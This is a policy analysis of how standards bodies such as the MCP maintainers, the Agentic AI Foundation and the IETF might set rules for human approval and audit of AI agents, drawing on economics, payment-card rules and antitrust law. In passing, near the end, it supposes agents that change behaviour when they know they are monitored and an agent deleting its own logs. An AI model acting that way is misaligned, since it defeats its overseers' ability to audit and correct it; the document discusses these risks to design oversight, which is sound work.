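The people who decide the wording of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) hold their positions as individuals. Companies have no reserved seats, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. Under its governance rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. In early December 2026, the Lead Maintainers were David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and there were six other Core Maintainers.

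Both Lead Maintainers, who each hold a final veto, work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion to the second of these posts in April 2026, along with the appointment of Clare Liguori of AWS as a Core Maintainer. At least one other Core Maintainer, Paul Carleton, also works for Anthropic, and another, Nick Cooper, works for OpenAI. Only Lead Maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules, which then need the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and of a Linux Foundation company. Anthropic has no formal right to these powers. But as long as both Lead Maintainers are its employees, no rule on oversight can enter MCP against their wishes, even if all 304 other members of the foundation support it.

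Suppose Consumer Reports wanted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to require hosts to ask the user before any payment. It could propose this without being a member of the foundation. Under MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, it would have to persuade the working group for that area to sponsor the idea, and it would have to supply working code. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, would then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. They look for a prototype, a clear benefit to MCP's users and developers, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles. After acceptance, the proposal would become final once Consumer Reports had added the specification text, a finished implementation and, where the new behaviour is visible in messages, a conformance test.

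The process starts open but becomes more restrictive. Authors have to record dissenting opinions and state the security implications, so objections are publicly documented. However, people who use agents but don't build them have no easy way to show "community support", and proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. The guidelines also advise authors to try an idea as an extension first where they can, which would leave the payment prompt optional.

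### Committees, markets and a mixture of both

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) examines whether it is better to settle a standard by negotiating or by racing to commit. In its model, two firms each prefer their own technology, but both would rather share either one than be incompatible. In the committee version, they meet repeatedly, and at each meeting a firm can insist on its own technology or give way. In the market version, they don't negotiate. Each can commit irrevocably to its own technology or wait, and if one commits first, the other follows. If both commit at once, they end up incompatible. In the mixed version, they negotiate, but either may commit on its own at any time.

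"Coordination Through Committees and Markets" (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares firms that negotiate a standard in a committee with firms that each choose one in the market and hope others follow. It finds that the committee is more likely to reach a common standard but takes longer, and that it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can also act alone, does better still, which is surprising because the option to walk out might seem to undermine the talks.

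In an invented example, two firms have three rounds to agree on a standard. Each earns 3 if its own technology becomes the standard, 2 if its rival's does and 0 if they never agree. If both give way at once, or both insist, they try again in the next round.

Start with the committee's last round. Let p be the chance that the rival gives way. Then

insisting earns 3p

giving way earns 2(1 − p)

A firm is willing either to give way or to hold out only if both have the same expected payoff, so the probability p that it gives way is 0.4. The firms agree if exactly one gives way, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. In earlier rounds each firm has less reason to give way, because it will have another chance to agree, and in the first of three rounds p is about 16%. The same method gives the results for the other two versions.

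| | Common standard in the first round | Common standard by the end of the third |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 49% | 70% |
| Committee | 28% | 78% |
| Both together | 49% | 80% |

Firms that compete in the market choose standards quickly but sometimes end up with incompatible ones, while firms that negotiate in a committee avoid this but take longer to agree. When firms can do both, holding out in the committee is less attractive because a rival may go ahead with its own standard, and the chance to concede in a meeting prevents some of the incompatible choices.

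Agent protocols have mostly followed the mixed route. Anthropic and Google committed first, and the talks came later. IBM gave way when it merged its protocol into A2A. Another example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and dashboards inside a conversation. OpenAI and a group of independent developers each already had their own way of doing this. Anthropic and OpenAI worked with those developers on a common version and launched it on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the foundation opened. Nalley credits the foundation's neutrality, although the companies had published the proposal in November, before the foundation existed.

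The model counts only the two firms' payoffs, so it can show that a consortium helps them agree, but not that what they agree on will be good for a traveller. It also leaves out the fact that real committees constantly compromise by making the disputed feature optional. In the example, each firm can expect a little under 2 from three rounds of argument, so if leaving an approval rule optional is worth 2.2 to each, both will accept that at the first meeting. This compromise becomes more tempting the faster a consortium wants to move.

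### Choosing a friendly forum

A sponsor can also choose which standards body to ask for an endorsement. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. The sponsor owns a technology and wants users to adopt it, but users are unsure of its quality. A standards body examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it. Some bodies favour sponsors and approve nearly everything, so users learn little from their endorsement. Others favour users, and their approval persuades users more but is harder to get. The sponsor can also offer concessions, such as cheaper licences.

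Simplified, users adopt an endorsed technology if

a + E(b | endorsed) + c ≥ 0

where a is what everyone already knows about its appeal, b is the hidden quality that the body discovers, E(b | endorsed) is the average quality of what that body approves, and c is the value of any concession. Suppose b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. If a is −2, the average approved technology must score at least 2, and a lenient body that approves everything above −6 is strict enough. The sponsor then has an 80% chance of approval. If a is −6, it needs a body that rejects everything below 2, and its chance falls to 40%. A concession worth 2 would let it use a body with a threshold of −2 and raise its chance to 60%. A sponsor whose technology users already want (a = 0 or more) can choose a body that approves anything.

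Lerner and Tirole therefore expect sponsors to choose the friendliest body that users will still believe, and sponsors with weaker technologies to accept tougher bodies and bigger concessions. They tested this with Benjamin Chiao in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007). They coded the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies for how much each body favoured sponsors and what concessions it required, mainly on disclosing and licensing patents. As the theory predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions. They also tended to receive higher-quality standards. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from.

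These are correlations across standards bodies at a single point in time, and judging how friendly a body is takes some interpretation. The concessions also concerned patents, so the study provides no direct evidence about safety rules.

The theory still describes MCP's move fairly well. By December 2025 developers already wanted the protocol, so Anthropic had little need for a standards body that would review it strictly, and it chose a host that left technical decisions with the existing maintainers. MCP's free licence fits the theory less well, though a company that sells models gives up very little revenue by offering one.

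It matters for oversight that the users a user-friendly body protects in the model are adopters, here mostly developers and companies. If banks refuse to adopt a protocol without approval records, its sponsor has a reason to seek out a body that insists on them. Hotel guests can't put the same pressure on the sponsor because they don't choose the protocol.

### Whether members would bind themselves

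There are good reasons to expect a consortium to require oversight. If one company's agent empties a customer's account, people may lose trust in other companies' agents too, so each member has an interest in its rivals' conduct. Under a common rule, no firm would lose customers for being the only one to interrupt them with a prompt. The Platinum members could put such a rule into practice quickly, since they include the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The banks that have joined also care about who is accountable when an agent acts, a question that Gilbert, the foundation's director, raised in October.

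The first opposing argument is that the same Platinum members would have to build the prompts, explain them to irritated customers and answer for failures. Many smaller members sell security products for agents. They would gain from a strict rule that customers need help to meet, but could lose from one that the standard software satisfied for free. A member that dislikes a proposal can ask for an extension instead of trying to defeat it.

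Other industries have also set their own safety standards. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984 damaged the chemical industry's reputation, American manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found no sign that members were improving faster. At the time, the programme had no real penalty for ignoring the code. American nuclear operators did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They created an institute that inspects every plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. A federal regulator can also shut a plant down.

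Companies in each industry shared a reputation, so a shared reputation alone doesn't seem to be enough. The nuclear programme also had inspections and a penalty for failing them. The Agentic AI Foundation has neither for human approval. It could create a penalty through its trademarks, as its sister body for cloud software does by letting companies call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a set of tests. An April 2026 version of the foundation's membership page offered Gold members early access to "conformance programs", so it has at least considered the idea. But such a test, like MCP's conformance suite, couldn't cover human review.

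### Payment-card security

The best example of a private consortium making a security standard compulsory comes from card payments. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004. Two years later, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card details, including encryption, restricted access and logging.

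The card networks, rather than the council, penalize violations. Each network requires the banks in its system to make sure that their merchants comply, and the banks write this into their contracts with merchants. A merchant that handles more than six million Visa payments a year needs an annual outside assessment, while a small shop usually fills in a questionnaire. After a breach, the network can charge the bank, and the bank can recover the money from the merchant. In 2010, for example, criminals broke into the payment systems of Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer. Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, the banks collected the money from Genesco, and Genesco sued Visa to get it back.

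A merchant can't easily refuse these terms, because it would have to stop taking cards. But a company can prepare for its annual assessment and then let its controls lapse. Verizon, which sells assessments, found that 55.4% of the organisations it examined in 2016 met every requirement when checked partway through the year, compared with 27.9% in 2019.

It is harder to tell whether compliance prevents breaches. Verizon has reported that none of the breached companies it investigated was fully compliant at the time. But investigators nearly always find some lapse when they search a company after a break-in, and they don't search companies that weren't breached. Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, the same year intruders were collecting data on more than 100 million cards. Target passed in September 2013 and lost details of 40 million cards before Christmas.

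The evidence is better for a related rule that shifted liability for losses without requiring merchants to do anything. From October 2015, American merchants without chip-card terminals generally became liable for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip would have stopped. Merchants bought millions of terminals, though no statute required them to. According to Visa, by December 2018 counterfeit fraud at merchants that had made the change was down 76% from September 2015. Total fraud fell by less because criminals shifted some of their activity online, where the chip doesn't help.

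The card companies wrote security rules whose costs fell mostly on merchants. Merchants resented this, and in 2016 their American trade body, the National Retail Federation, urged the Federal Trade Commission to stop treating PCI DSS as a benchmark, partly because the card companies control it. By contrast, if the leading members of the Agentic AI Foundation adopted a rule on human approval, they would be imposing it largely on themselves. PCI DSS therefore shows that a consortium can make a standard binding, but it is weaker evidence that a consortium will do so when its own members pay.

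### Proof of consent in agent payments

Agent protocols for payments also come closest to requiring evidence of human approval. Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with a set of signed records called mandates. If the traveller is present, the hotel's agent prepares a cart with the room and price, and the traveller signs it with a key, typically stored on a phone. If the traveller is away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which might allow any three-star room in Lisbon for under €400, and the agent buys within those limits. The bank or card network receives a separate mandate showing that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

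Other protocols ask for less. The table compares four as their developers first published them.

| Protocol | What the seller can check | Where the loss tends to fall if the buyer denies agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The buyer's signature on a cart, or on limits set in advance | Wherever the payment network's rules put it, with the mandate as evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A payment token limited to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Usually the seller, under existing card rules |
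| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | A signature from an agent that Visa has approved | Wherever Visa's card rules put it |
| x402 (Coinbase) | A signature from the wallet that pays | The buyer, because the transfer is final |

All four are stricter about payment than MCP is about ordinary tool calls, plausibly because of liability. American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, so the rest falls on the bank or the merchant. In an online sale the merchant usually bears the loss, but it generally passes to the bank if the bank has verified the customer through a system called 3-D Secure. Proof that the customer agreed is therefore worth money to the merchant. Google's announcement of AP2 listed accountability for wrong or fraudulent purchases among the problems the protocol was meant to solve.

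The x402 protocol supports this explanation. It moves digital currency in payments that buyers have no right to reverse, so a seller loses nothing if a buyer later objects. The seller checks only that the wallet's key signed the transfer. An agent can hold that key, in which case the signature is not evidence of what the agent's owner wanted.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol fits this pattern less well. Its merchants face the same card rules as AP2's, but it doesn't require the buyer's signature. Instead, it relies on the shopping application to get the buyer's confirmation and limits what the payment token can do. Liability may push firms to adopt some control without determining which one, and a narrow token is easier to introduce than a new signature system. The payments industry had also authenticated customers for decades before agents appeared, and European law already requires it for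 many online payments. Four protocols are too few to separate these influences.

A signed AP2 cart shows that somebody unlocked the phone and approved a particular total, which is much better evidence than MCP's "accept", but it doesn't show that they noticed the non-refundable deposit. An intent mandate is a form of containment, because the traveller approves a budget and never sees the final choice. AP2 also doesn't make card networks reward merchants for using it. If Visa or Mastercard moved losses away from merchants that supply a valid mandate, as they do with 3-D Secure, sellers would have a reason to insist on one. Visa and American Express are both Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, but they could do this through their own contracts without consulting the foundation.

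Payment networks have a process for resolving disputed charges, but most of what agents do has no equivalent. If an agent deletes a client's files or sends a medical record to the wrong address, no network decides within weeks who pays.

### Antitrust limits

A consortium that wanted to exclude agents that lack approval controls would also have to consider competition law. Its members are rivals, and an agreement among rivals not to deal with another firm can be illegal even if they give safety as the reason. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a product standard against its effect on competition, and they look closely at how the group adopted it.

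*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, shows how companies can pack a standards vote to block a rival product. Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which were traditionally steel. A maker of plastic conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in its model electrical code. Steel companies, which argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. It lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but a jury found that they had restrained trade, and the Supreme Court held that the immunity for lobbying governments did not protect them.

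A large model provider could end up in a similar position. Suppose the foundation's members adopted an approval format that only big companies could afford to implement, and refused connections from everyone else. A start-up could argue that safety was a pretext. The members would be less exposed to that charge if they set a rule for the result an agent must achieve, offered a low-cost test open to anyone, and provided a way to appeal.

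Under a 2004 American statute, a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work faces actual damages instead of triple damages if it loses an antitrust case. This protection applies to bodies whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part. A group in which eight firms hold eight of the nine board seats might struggle to show balance.

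Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on standards normally raises no competition concern if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms, and no one is obliged to comply with it. A consortium that requires its members to use human approval therefore loses this presumption. It can still defend the rule by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and that no less restrictive rule would work, but a cautious lawyer will advise recommending approval instead of requiring it.

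A firm acting alone has more legal freedom. Anthropic can reject a server from its own directory without making an agreement with OpenAI or Google, although a dominant company can still break the law by excluding rivals unfairly. Card networks likewise set many of their terms individually, even though they maintain PCI DSS together. A foundation can use this freedom by publishing a strict approval profile and a test, and letting each model provider, bank and buyer decide separately whether to require it.

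## Convergence through open standards bodies

An open standards body such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) could write the approval rules instead. The IETF charges no membership fee, so a consumer advocate can join a working group on the same terms as a Google engineer. Agent developers already rely on IETF documents for logins and signatures, and in 2026 some engineers asked the IETF to take on agent communication as well. Participants liked the idea but rejected the proposed scope.

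### How a proposal becomes a standard

The IETF does its technical work in working groups. Each group has a short charter that lists what it will produce and what it must not work on. The groups belong to subject areas, each of which has directors. According to a draft revision of the working group rules (IETF, 2024), a nominating committee selects these directors, who form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) together with the IETF's chair.

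People who want a new IETF group usually ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. If the session goes well, an area director takes a draft charter to the IESG, which puts it out for comment and later decides whether to approve it. The agenda in IESG (2024) lists the comment and approval steps separately, and WIMSE, a group on identity for software workloads, had reached the approval step.

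Once a group exists, its chairs look for rough consensus. Under the IETF's rules, 51% support is too little and 99% is more than enough. Pete Resnick's RFC 7282 (2014) explains that chairs should consider whether the group has answered each objection, not how many people raised it. Five people may therefore block a hundred if they have found a flaw that nobody has addressed, or prevail over a hundred who are repeating a point the group has already dealt with. Chairs confirm the result on a mailing list, so people who can't travel have the same say. The whole IETF can then comment, and any area director can hold up the draft until its authors resolve a serious problem.

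A safety researcher with no product to sell could therefore stop a flawed approval format. With MCP, only the maintainers can do that. A company that dislikes the format can use the same procedure to delay it.

The W3C gives its members more formal power, since each has one vote when they review a new charter or a finished standard. Anyone may join a W3C community group for free, but these groups can't publish standards. One of them works on agent protocols. The index of its mailing list, W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from August 2025 by subject* (2025), records the group's first drafts of a protocol and of use cases.

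The two bodies also differ in how much working code they require. Before a W3C group can finish a standard, it has to show experience with implementations, normally two independent ones for each feature. The IETF usually requires none for a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, so it can publish a protocol that hardly anyone goes on to use, as happened with BGPsec.

### The session in Vienna

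The agent proposal grew out of a side meeting at an IETF gathering in late 2025. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes the side meeting as well attended. In January 2026, Raggett summarised an ambitious early draft charter under which the IETF would write its own protocol for collaboration between agents, with A2A as the baseline. A BoF in Shenzhen that March tried to coordinate the competing efforts. According to Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, it covered work at the IETF, the W3C and the Linux Foundation, and could not itself lead to a new group.

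Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, then asked for a BoF that could. The request lists nine proponents, most from telecoms and network equipment firms, several of them Chinese, and none from Anthropic or Google. By the time the BoF met in Vienna on 23 July, the proponents had dropped the plan for a complete agent protocol. The new group, agentproto, would instead write a session protocol to run underneath MCP and A2A, along with a framework showing how the pieces fit together.

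A session here is a shared record of who is taking part in a piece of work and what they have agreed so far. In the proponents' example of a business trip, the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the instruction has to reach the right agents at several firms, even if one of them is in the middle of a large file transfer. Getting such instructions through would help people interrupt agents, since A2A lets a client request cancellation but doesn't guarantee it.

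The chairs asked for eight shows of hands. The results come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI tool and in which speakers' names are provisional.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 | 63% |
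| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 | 84% |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 | 84% |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 | 23% |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 | 61% |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 | 75% |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 | 89% |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 | 60% |

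None of these counts was binding, and only about 210 of the meeting's 1,779 on-site and online participants took part. If the same 210 people answered the questions on scope and on forming a group, at least 68 of them wanted a group but rejected its proposed scope. Those answers do not necessarily conflict, because the question about forming a group referred only to a charter "based on" the draft.

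They rejected it for different reasons. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of features that would make something new possible, and Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework. Others asked for additions. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete", so some of the 124 may have thought the scope too narrow.

The answers to the last question, which the chairs added during the session, should worry the proponents most. For every person who would implement the result, more than three offered to write or review drafts. Many engineers can't commit their employers' products in a show of hands, which may explain why 40 people had no opinion. Still, 28 said they wouldn't implement it, and an agent protocol offers little protection if few people implement it.

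### Confirmation, audit and ownership

The draft charter in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) puts "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, such as preventing a model from hallucinating. But it makes an exception for limiting the damage from hallucinations through user confirmation at the protocol level.

Several other parts of the draft deal with oversight and containment. An agent would have an identity separate from its user's, so a company could revoke the agent's access without locking the user out, and could tell the agent's actions from the user's in its records. Agents would get tokens tied to specific operations. The framework would describe how to request confirmation before an agent acts and what evidence an operation requires.

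However, the group would not design user interfaces. It could define a message asking the traveller to approve a non-refundable deposit in Lisbon, and perhaps a signed reply, but not what appears on the traveller's screen. The draft charter also has no rule on when an agent must ask for approval, so the group could easily leave the same gap as A2A.

Some speakers thought the draft left out too much. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security altogether and wanted the protocol to carry audit signals so that applications could detect misuse such as faked calls. Pamela Dingle pointed out that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available to receive the message. In the hotel example, the travel company might revoke its agent's token after that agent had handed the payment to another firm's agent. The second agent would also need to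 receive notice of the revocation.

The draft gives auditability as a reason for separate agent identities, but Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire. An audit six months later may identify a token that no longer exists and a software process that nobody can trace to an owner. He asked whether the group would list durable ownership as a missing piece or assume somebody else was handling it. Thomas Hardjono asked a related question about naming an owner for legal liability and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested.

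The proponents mostly answered such points by referring to other groups. Suresh Krishnan expected rules on what an agent may do to come from the OAuth group, which maintains the login standard that MCP uses. Under the draft charter, agent identity is left to WIMSE. This division makes technical sense because those groups have the experts, but each group can meet its own charter without any of them deciding who is accountable for an agent.

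Farrell's more basic objection was that an agent several steps down a chain may need information about everything the earlier parties authorized, and he saw no proof that systems could pass this around safely. He preferred to wait for someone else to build a working example and then fill the gaps. Cullen Jennings, a proponent, had similar doubts but drew the opposite conclusion. Jennings argued that some uses of agents might have no reasonably secure solution today, and that the IETF's strict approach to security and privacy was a reason to do the work there.

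### Why MCP and A2A would rebuild on an IETF layer

Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities to move to a new session layer when their protocols already handled sessions and context at scale. Parisa Foroughi added that A2A already gives agents working towards the same goal a shared context identifier. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove its sessions, which it did in a release five days later.

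Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that it needed a better design that would keep track of a conversation without tying it to a single machine. That may be right for voice and video, where delays matter and an agent has to stop talking when a person interrupts. Most tool calls, such as a calendar lookup, don't need this, so MCP's maintainers are unlikely to welcome the return of sessions underneath the protocol to support them.

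Rebuilding on an IETF version has a precedent in QUIC, a faster way of carrying web traffic that Google designed and ran between Chrome and its own services for several years. The IETF formed a group in 2016, redesigned much of the protocol and published it in 2021, and Google moved to the new version. But Google had itself brought QUIC to the IETF, and it controlled software at both ends of the connection. Agentproto's proponents would have to persuade Anthropic, Google and the maintainers of both agent protocols to adopt a layer that none of them had requested.

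The maintainers weren't hostile, and Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter. Trammell suggested a smaller role for the IETF, defining exactly what a context identifier means so that A2A and others could incorporate the definition. MCP and A2A have already borrowed from the IETF in this way, and a signed approval format could spread the same way without replacing either protocol.

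### Discovery, identity and audit since July

The IETF has made more formal progress on discovery. The IESG has approved a charter for the DAWN group, which will work out how agents find basic facts about each other, such as their addresses and the protocols they use. The IETF charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026, last updated 22 October), gives the example of finding all the agents in a shop. The group will consider building on the domain name system, which already turns web names into addresses.

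DAWN's charter excludes ranking, searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. A travel company could use DAWN's protocol to find the agents of a hotel group it already knows, but would have to find out elsewhere whether those agents ask before taking a deposit. The narrow scope probably helped DAWN get its charter. It also leaves companies that run search services to decide which agents deserve to be found.

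Much of the work on identity and permission adapts existing standards. A draft posted at the IETF describes how companies could apply or extend widely used standards to agents. At the Vienna session, Kathleen Moriarty said people had found OAuth a poor fit and pointed to alternatives. Dick Hardt's alternative, AAuth, gives an agent a "mission" that covers many interactions in pursuit of one goal. Ted Hardie replied that a token showing that a request belongs to a mission should remain separate from one that authorizes an action. The distinction matters for containment, because a hotel that confused the two might treat proof that a booking is part of a trip as permission to charge the traveler's card.

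Web Bot Auth, which identifies the agent making a request, also has an IETF group. Flanagan contrasts it with AIPREF, a group that lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content but doesn't try to enforce those wishes or check whether anyone respected them. Standards for human oversight could have the same weakness, since an agent could carry a standard "ask a human first" label that the next agent ignores.

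The IETF held a separate BoF session on audit at its next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The request for the session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposes common formats for audit records and a way to pass audit information along a chain of agents. Its three proponents include Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Dingle of Microsoft, who raised the problem of revocation in July.

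The technical starting point is *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in which Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that existing logs tend to capture isolated events and lose the links between what a user intended, whom the user authorized and what happened. If a hotel charges a traveller twice, its log may show two valid requests without showing that the traveller approved only one. Their September revision, retitled *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is still a personal submission with no formal standing at the IETF.

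The IETF agenda for the session set aside time for the difference between logging and auditing, for privacy, and for questions to the room at the end. It doesn't record the answers, and even after a favourable show of hands, the IESG would still have had to decide on the charter. The agenda and DAWN's charter both list agentproto as related work, so the effort was still active in the autumn, but neither document shows that agentproto had obtained its own charter.

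APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) describes how one participant imagines the pieces might fit together in four layers: IPv6 for addresses, the domain name system for names, DAWN for discovery and agentproto for communication. The participant calls this an early vision, not an agreed design. Audit and human approval are not among the layers.

### How commercial conflict slows the IETF

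Agreeing on a standard can still be slow when the charter is well chosen. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied why the time the IETF took to agree on a standard more than doubled between 1993 and 2003. The internet became a business in those years, and companies had more to gain or lose from a technical choice.

Simcoe studied more than 2,000 proposals to IETF working groups and measured how commercial each group was by the share of its mailing-list messages that came from company addresses. Companies may be drawn to the hardest problems, which take longer anyway, so simply comparing commercial and academic groups would mislead. Simcoe therefore compared standards-track documents with informational and experimental ones. Firms have a reason to fight over standards-track documents because these carry the IETF's endorsement. The other documents go through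 much of the same process but don't give any firm's technology official status.

If S is the average time for a standard and N the average time for a document that isn't one, the delay due to conflict is

(S − N in commercial groups) − (S − N in other groups)

Suppose, using invented figures, that in commercial groups standards take 30 months and other documents take 19, while elsewhere they take 20 and 17. The gap is 11 months in commercial groups and 3 elsewhere, so the conflict adds 8 months. Harder technology would slow both kinds of document, so its effect would mostly cancel out.

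Commercial participation in the IETF was associated with longer delays for standards but not for other documents. Simcoe concludes that conflict over who would benefit accounts for a substantial part of the slowdown. The method would exaggerate this effect if companies brought their hardest problems specifically to the standards track. The data also come from a period when the IETF was growing and its participants were changing, so the effect may be a different size today.

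The study suggests that the least binding parts of the work on agents could arrive first. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend their audit architecture as an informational document, and agentproto's use cases would be informational too. The session protocol would be on the standards track, where firms that have already built something different have reason to object. Firms would also have reason to object to a rule on approval if it suited one company's existing product better than another's. As in a consortium, they might accept an optional feature to end the argument.

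### The refusal to design for wiretapping

The IETF has twice faced demands to let third parties monitor traffic, and it largely refused both times. In 1999, engineers working on internet telephony asked whether their protocols should help the police listen to calls, as American law required of telephone companies. After a long debate, the IETF's leadership published RFC 2804 in 2000, stating that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards.

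The document takes no moral position on wiretapping. It argues that the IETF serves many countries with different laws, that an extra way into a system makes it more complicated and so less secure, and that the police could often use existing tools. It also favours publishing wiretapping methods openly so that others can examine them. Cisco did this in 2004 with RFC 3924, an informational description of how its equipment handles legal interception. Companies could therefore comply with the law without the IETF requiring a wiretapping feature in every implementation.

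RFC 2804 defines wiretapping narrowly. A message must reach a third party without the sender or any recipient knowing. The sender must normally expect that only the recipients, or people bound to keep it confidential, will see the message. The third party must also be deliberately targeting one of the people communicating.

A travel company that records its own agent's messages isn't wiretapping as RFC 2804 defines it, because the sender knows about the recording. A traveller who approves a deposit isn't wiretapping either, since the traveller is part of the transaction. RFC 2804 is therefore a poor argument against human oversight in general. It is relevant if a government wants every agent protocol to include a hidden channel that lets officials watch.

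Monitoring for deception is a harder case, because an operator may want to hide the monitor from the agent so that the agent can't adjust its behaviour. If the operator counts as the sender, the definition isn't met, because the sender knows about the monitor. But the hotel's guests may not know that someone else's safety monitor is copying their details, so an audit format would still have to limit what the monitor collects.

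### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The second demand came from companies that wanted to inspect traffic in their own data centres. In a common older method of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, the visitor's browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. A bank could copy the matching private key to a monitoring device, which could then decrypt all the server's traffic, including old recordings.

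TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed that method. For connections set up from scratch with a certificate, the client picks a fresh secret number a and the server a fresh b. They send each other gᵃ and gᵇ, calculated in a way that makes a and b impractical to recover, and both can then compute the same key:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

If both sides discard a and b afterwards, neither someone who later steals the server's long-term key nor the bank's monitoring device can decrypt a recording.

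In 2016, an association of American financial firms asked the IETF's TLS group to keep the old method. Its members used that method to find fraud and malware and to trace faults through complicated systems. The group refused. Two later proposals would have let servers share keys with a monitor, the second only if the client agreed, but neither won rough consensus.

The supporters then took their idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation, looking for a forum more likely to accept it. Later in 2018, ETSI published a variant in which the server keeps the same b for many connections and gives a copy to the monitor. The monitor reads gᵃ from the network and computes gᵃᵇ. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to such a server without detecting anything unusual. ETSI first called the variant Enterprise TLS and dropped "TLS" from the name after the IETF objected.

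Privacy advocates think the IETF was right. A thief or a government that obtained b could read the same traffic as the bank, and visitors had no easy way to find out. Leaving the feature out of TLS also kept ordinary websites from acquiring it by default. Data-centre operators think the IETF was designing for the public internet and gave too little weight to legitimate monitoring on private networks. Their alternatives, such as recording traffic on every server or decrypting it at several points along the way, were more expensive. The banks' letter also came late, more than two years after the TLS group started work on the new version.

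Opponents of the monitoring proposals replied that a bank owns its servers and can keep records there. The same answer works for a travel company monitoring its own agent, because the application running the agent has access to every message before it is encrypted. The company can also send the agent's traffic through a gateway that both sides of the encrypted connection treat as a legitimate endpoint, which doesn't require weakening TLS.

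A hotel can't learn from encryption whether the traveller approved a deposit. Breaking the encryption wouldn't help either, since the hotel can already read the request and the missing evidence has to come from the traveller's side. A standards body that refused to weaken encryption could therefore still support signed approvals, which use the same kind of cryptography its participants like.

The operators' complaint applies better to failures inside a company. A record kept by an application is only as reliable as that application. An independent monitor on the network would be valuable if an attacker took over the application, or if an agent with broad permissions deleted its own logs. Companies that want such a monitor should raise it with agentproto and AUDIT now, before the designs are final.

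### Which oversight rules an open body might accept

The IETF has accepted monitoring that reveals little and that endpoints control. QUIC encrypts nearly all the information that network operators had used to measure delay, so after another long argument the IETF added one visible bit whose rate of flipping shows the delay. Supporting the bit is optional, and software that uses it must still turn it off on at least one in sixteen connections, chosen at random, so that those who always disable it don't stand out. An audit format for agents could similarly show outsiders an identifier and a time but not the contents of the booking.

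Safeguards for outsiders are harder to get through the W3C when they would burden its members. In 2017, the organisation was finishing a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted members to promise not to sue security researchers who examined such systems. The W3C went ahead without the promise after a final ballot in which 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned. The promise concerned legal rights rather than human approval, but it too would have required companies to accept a burden to protect outsiders.

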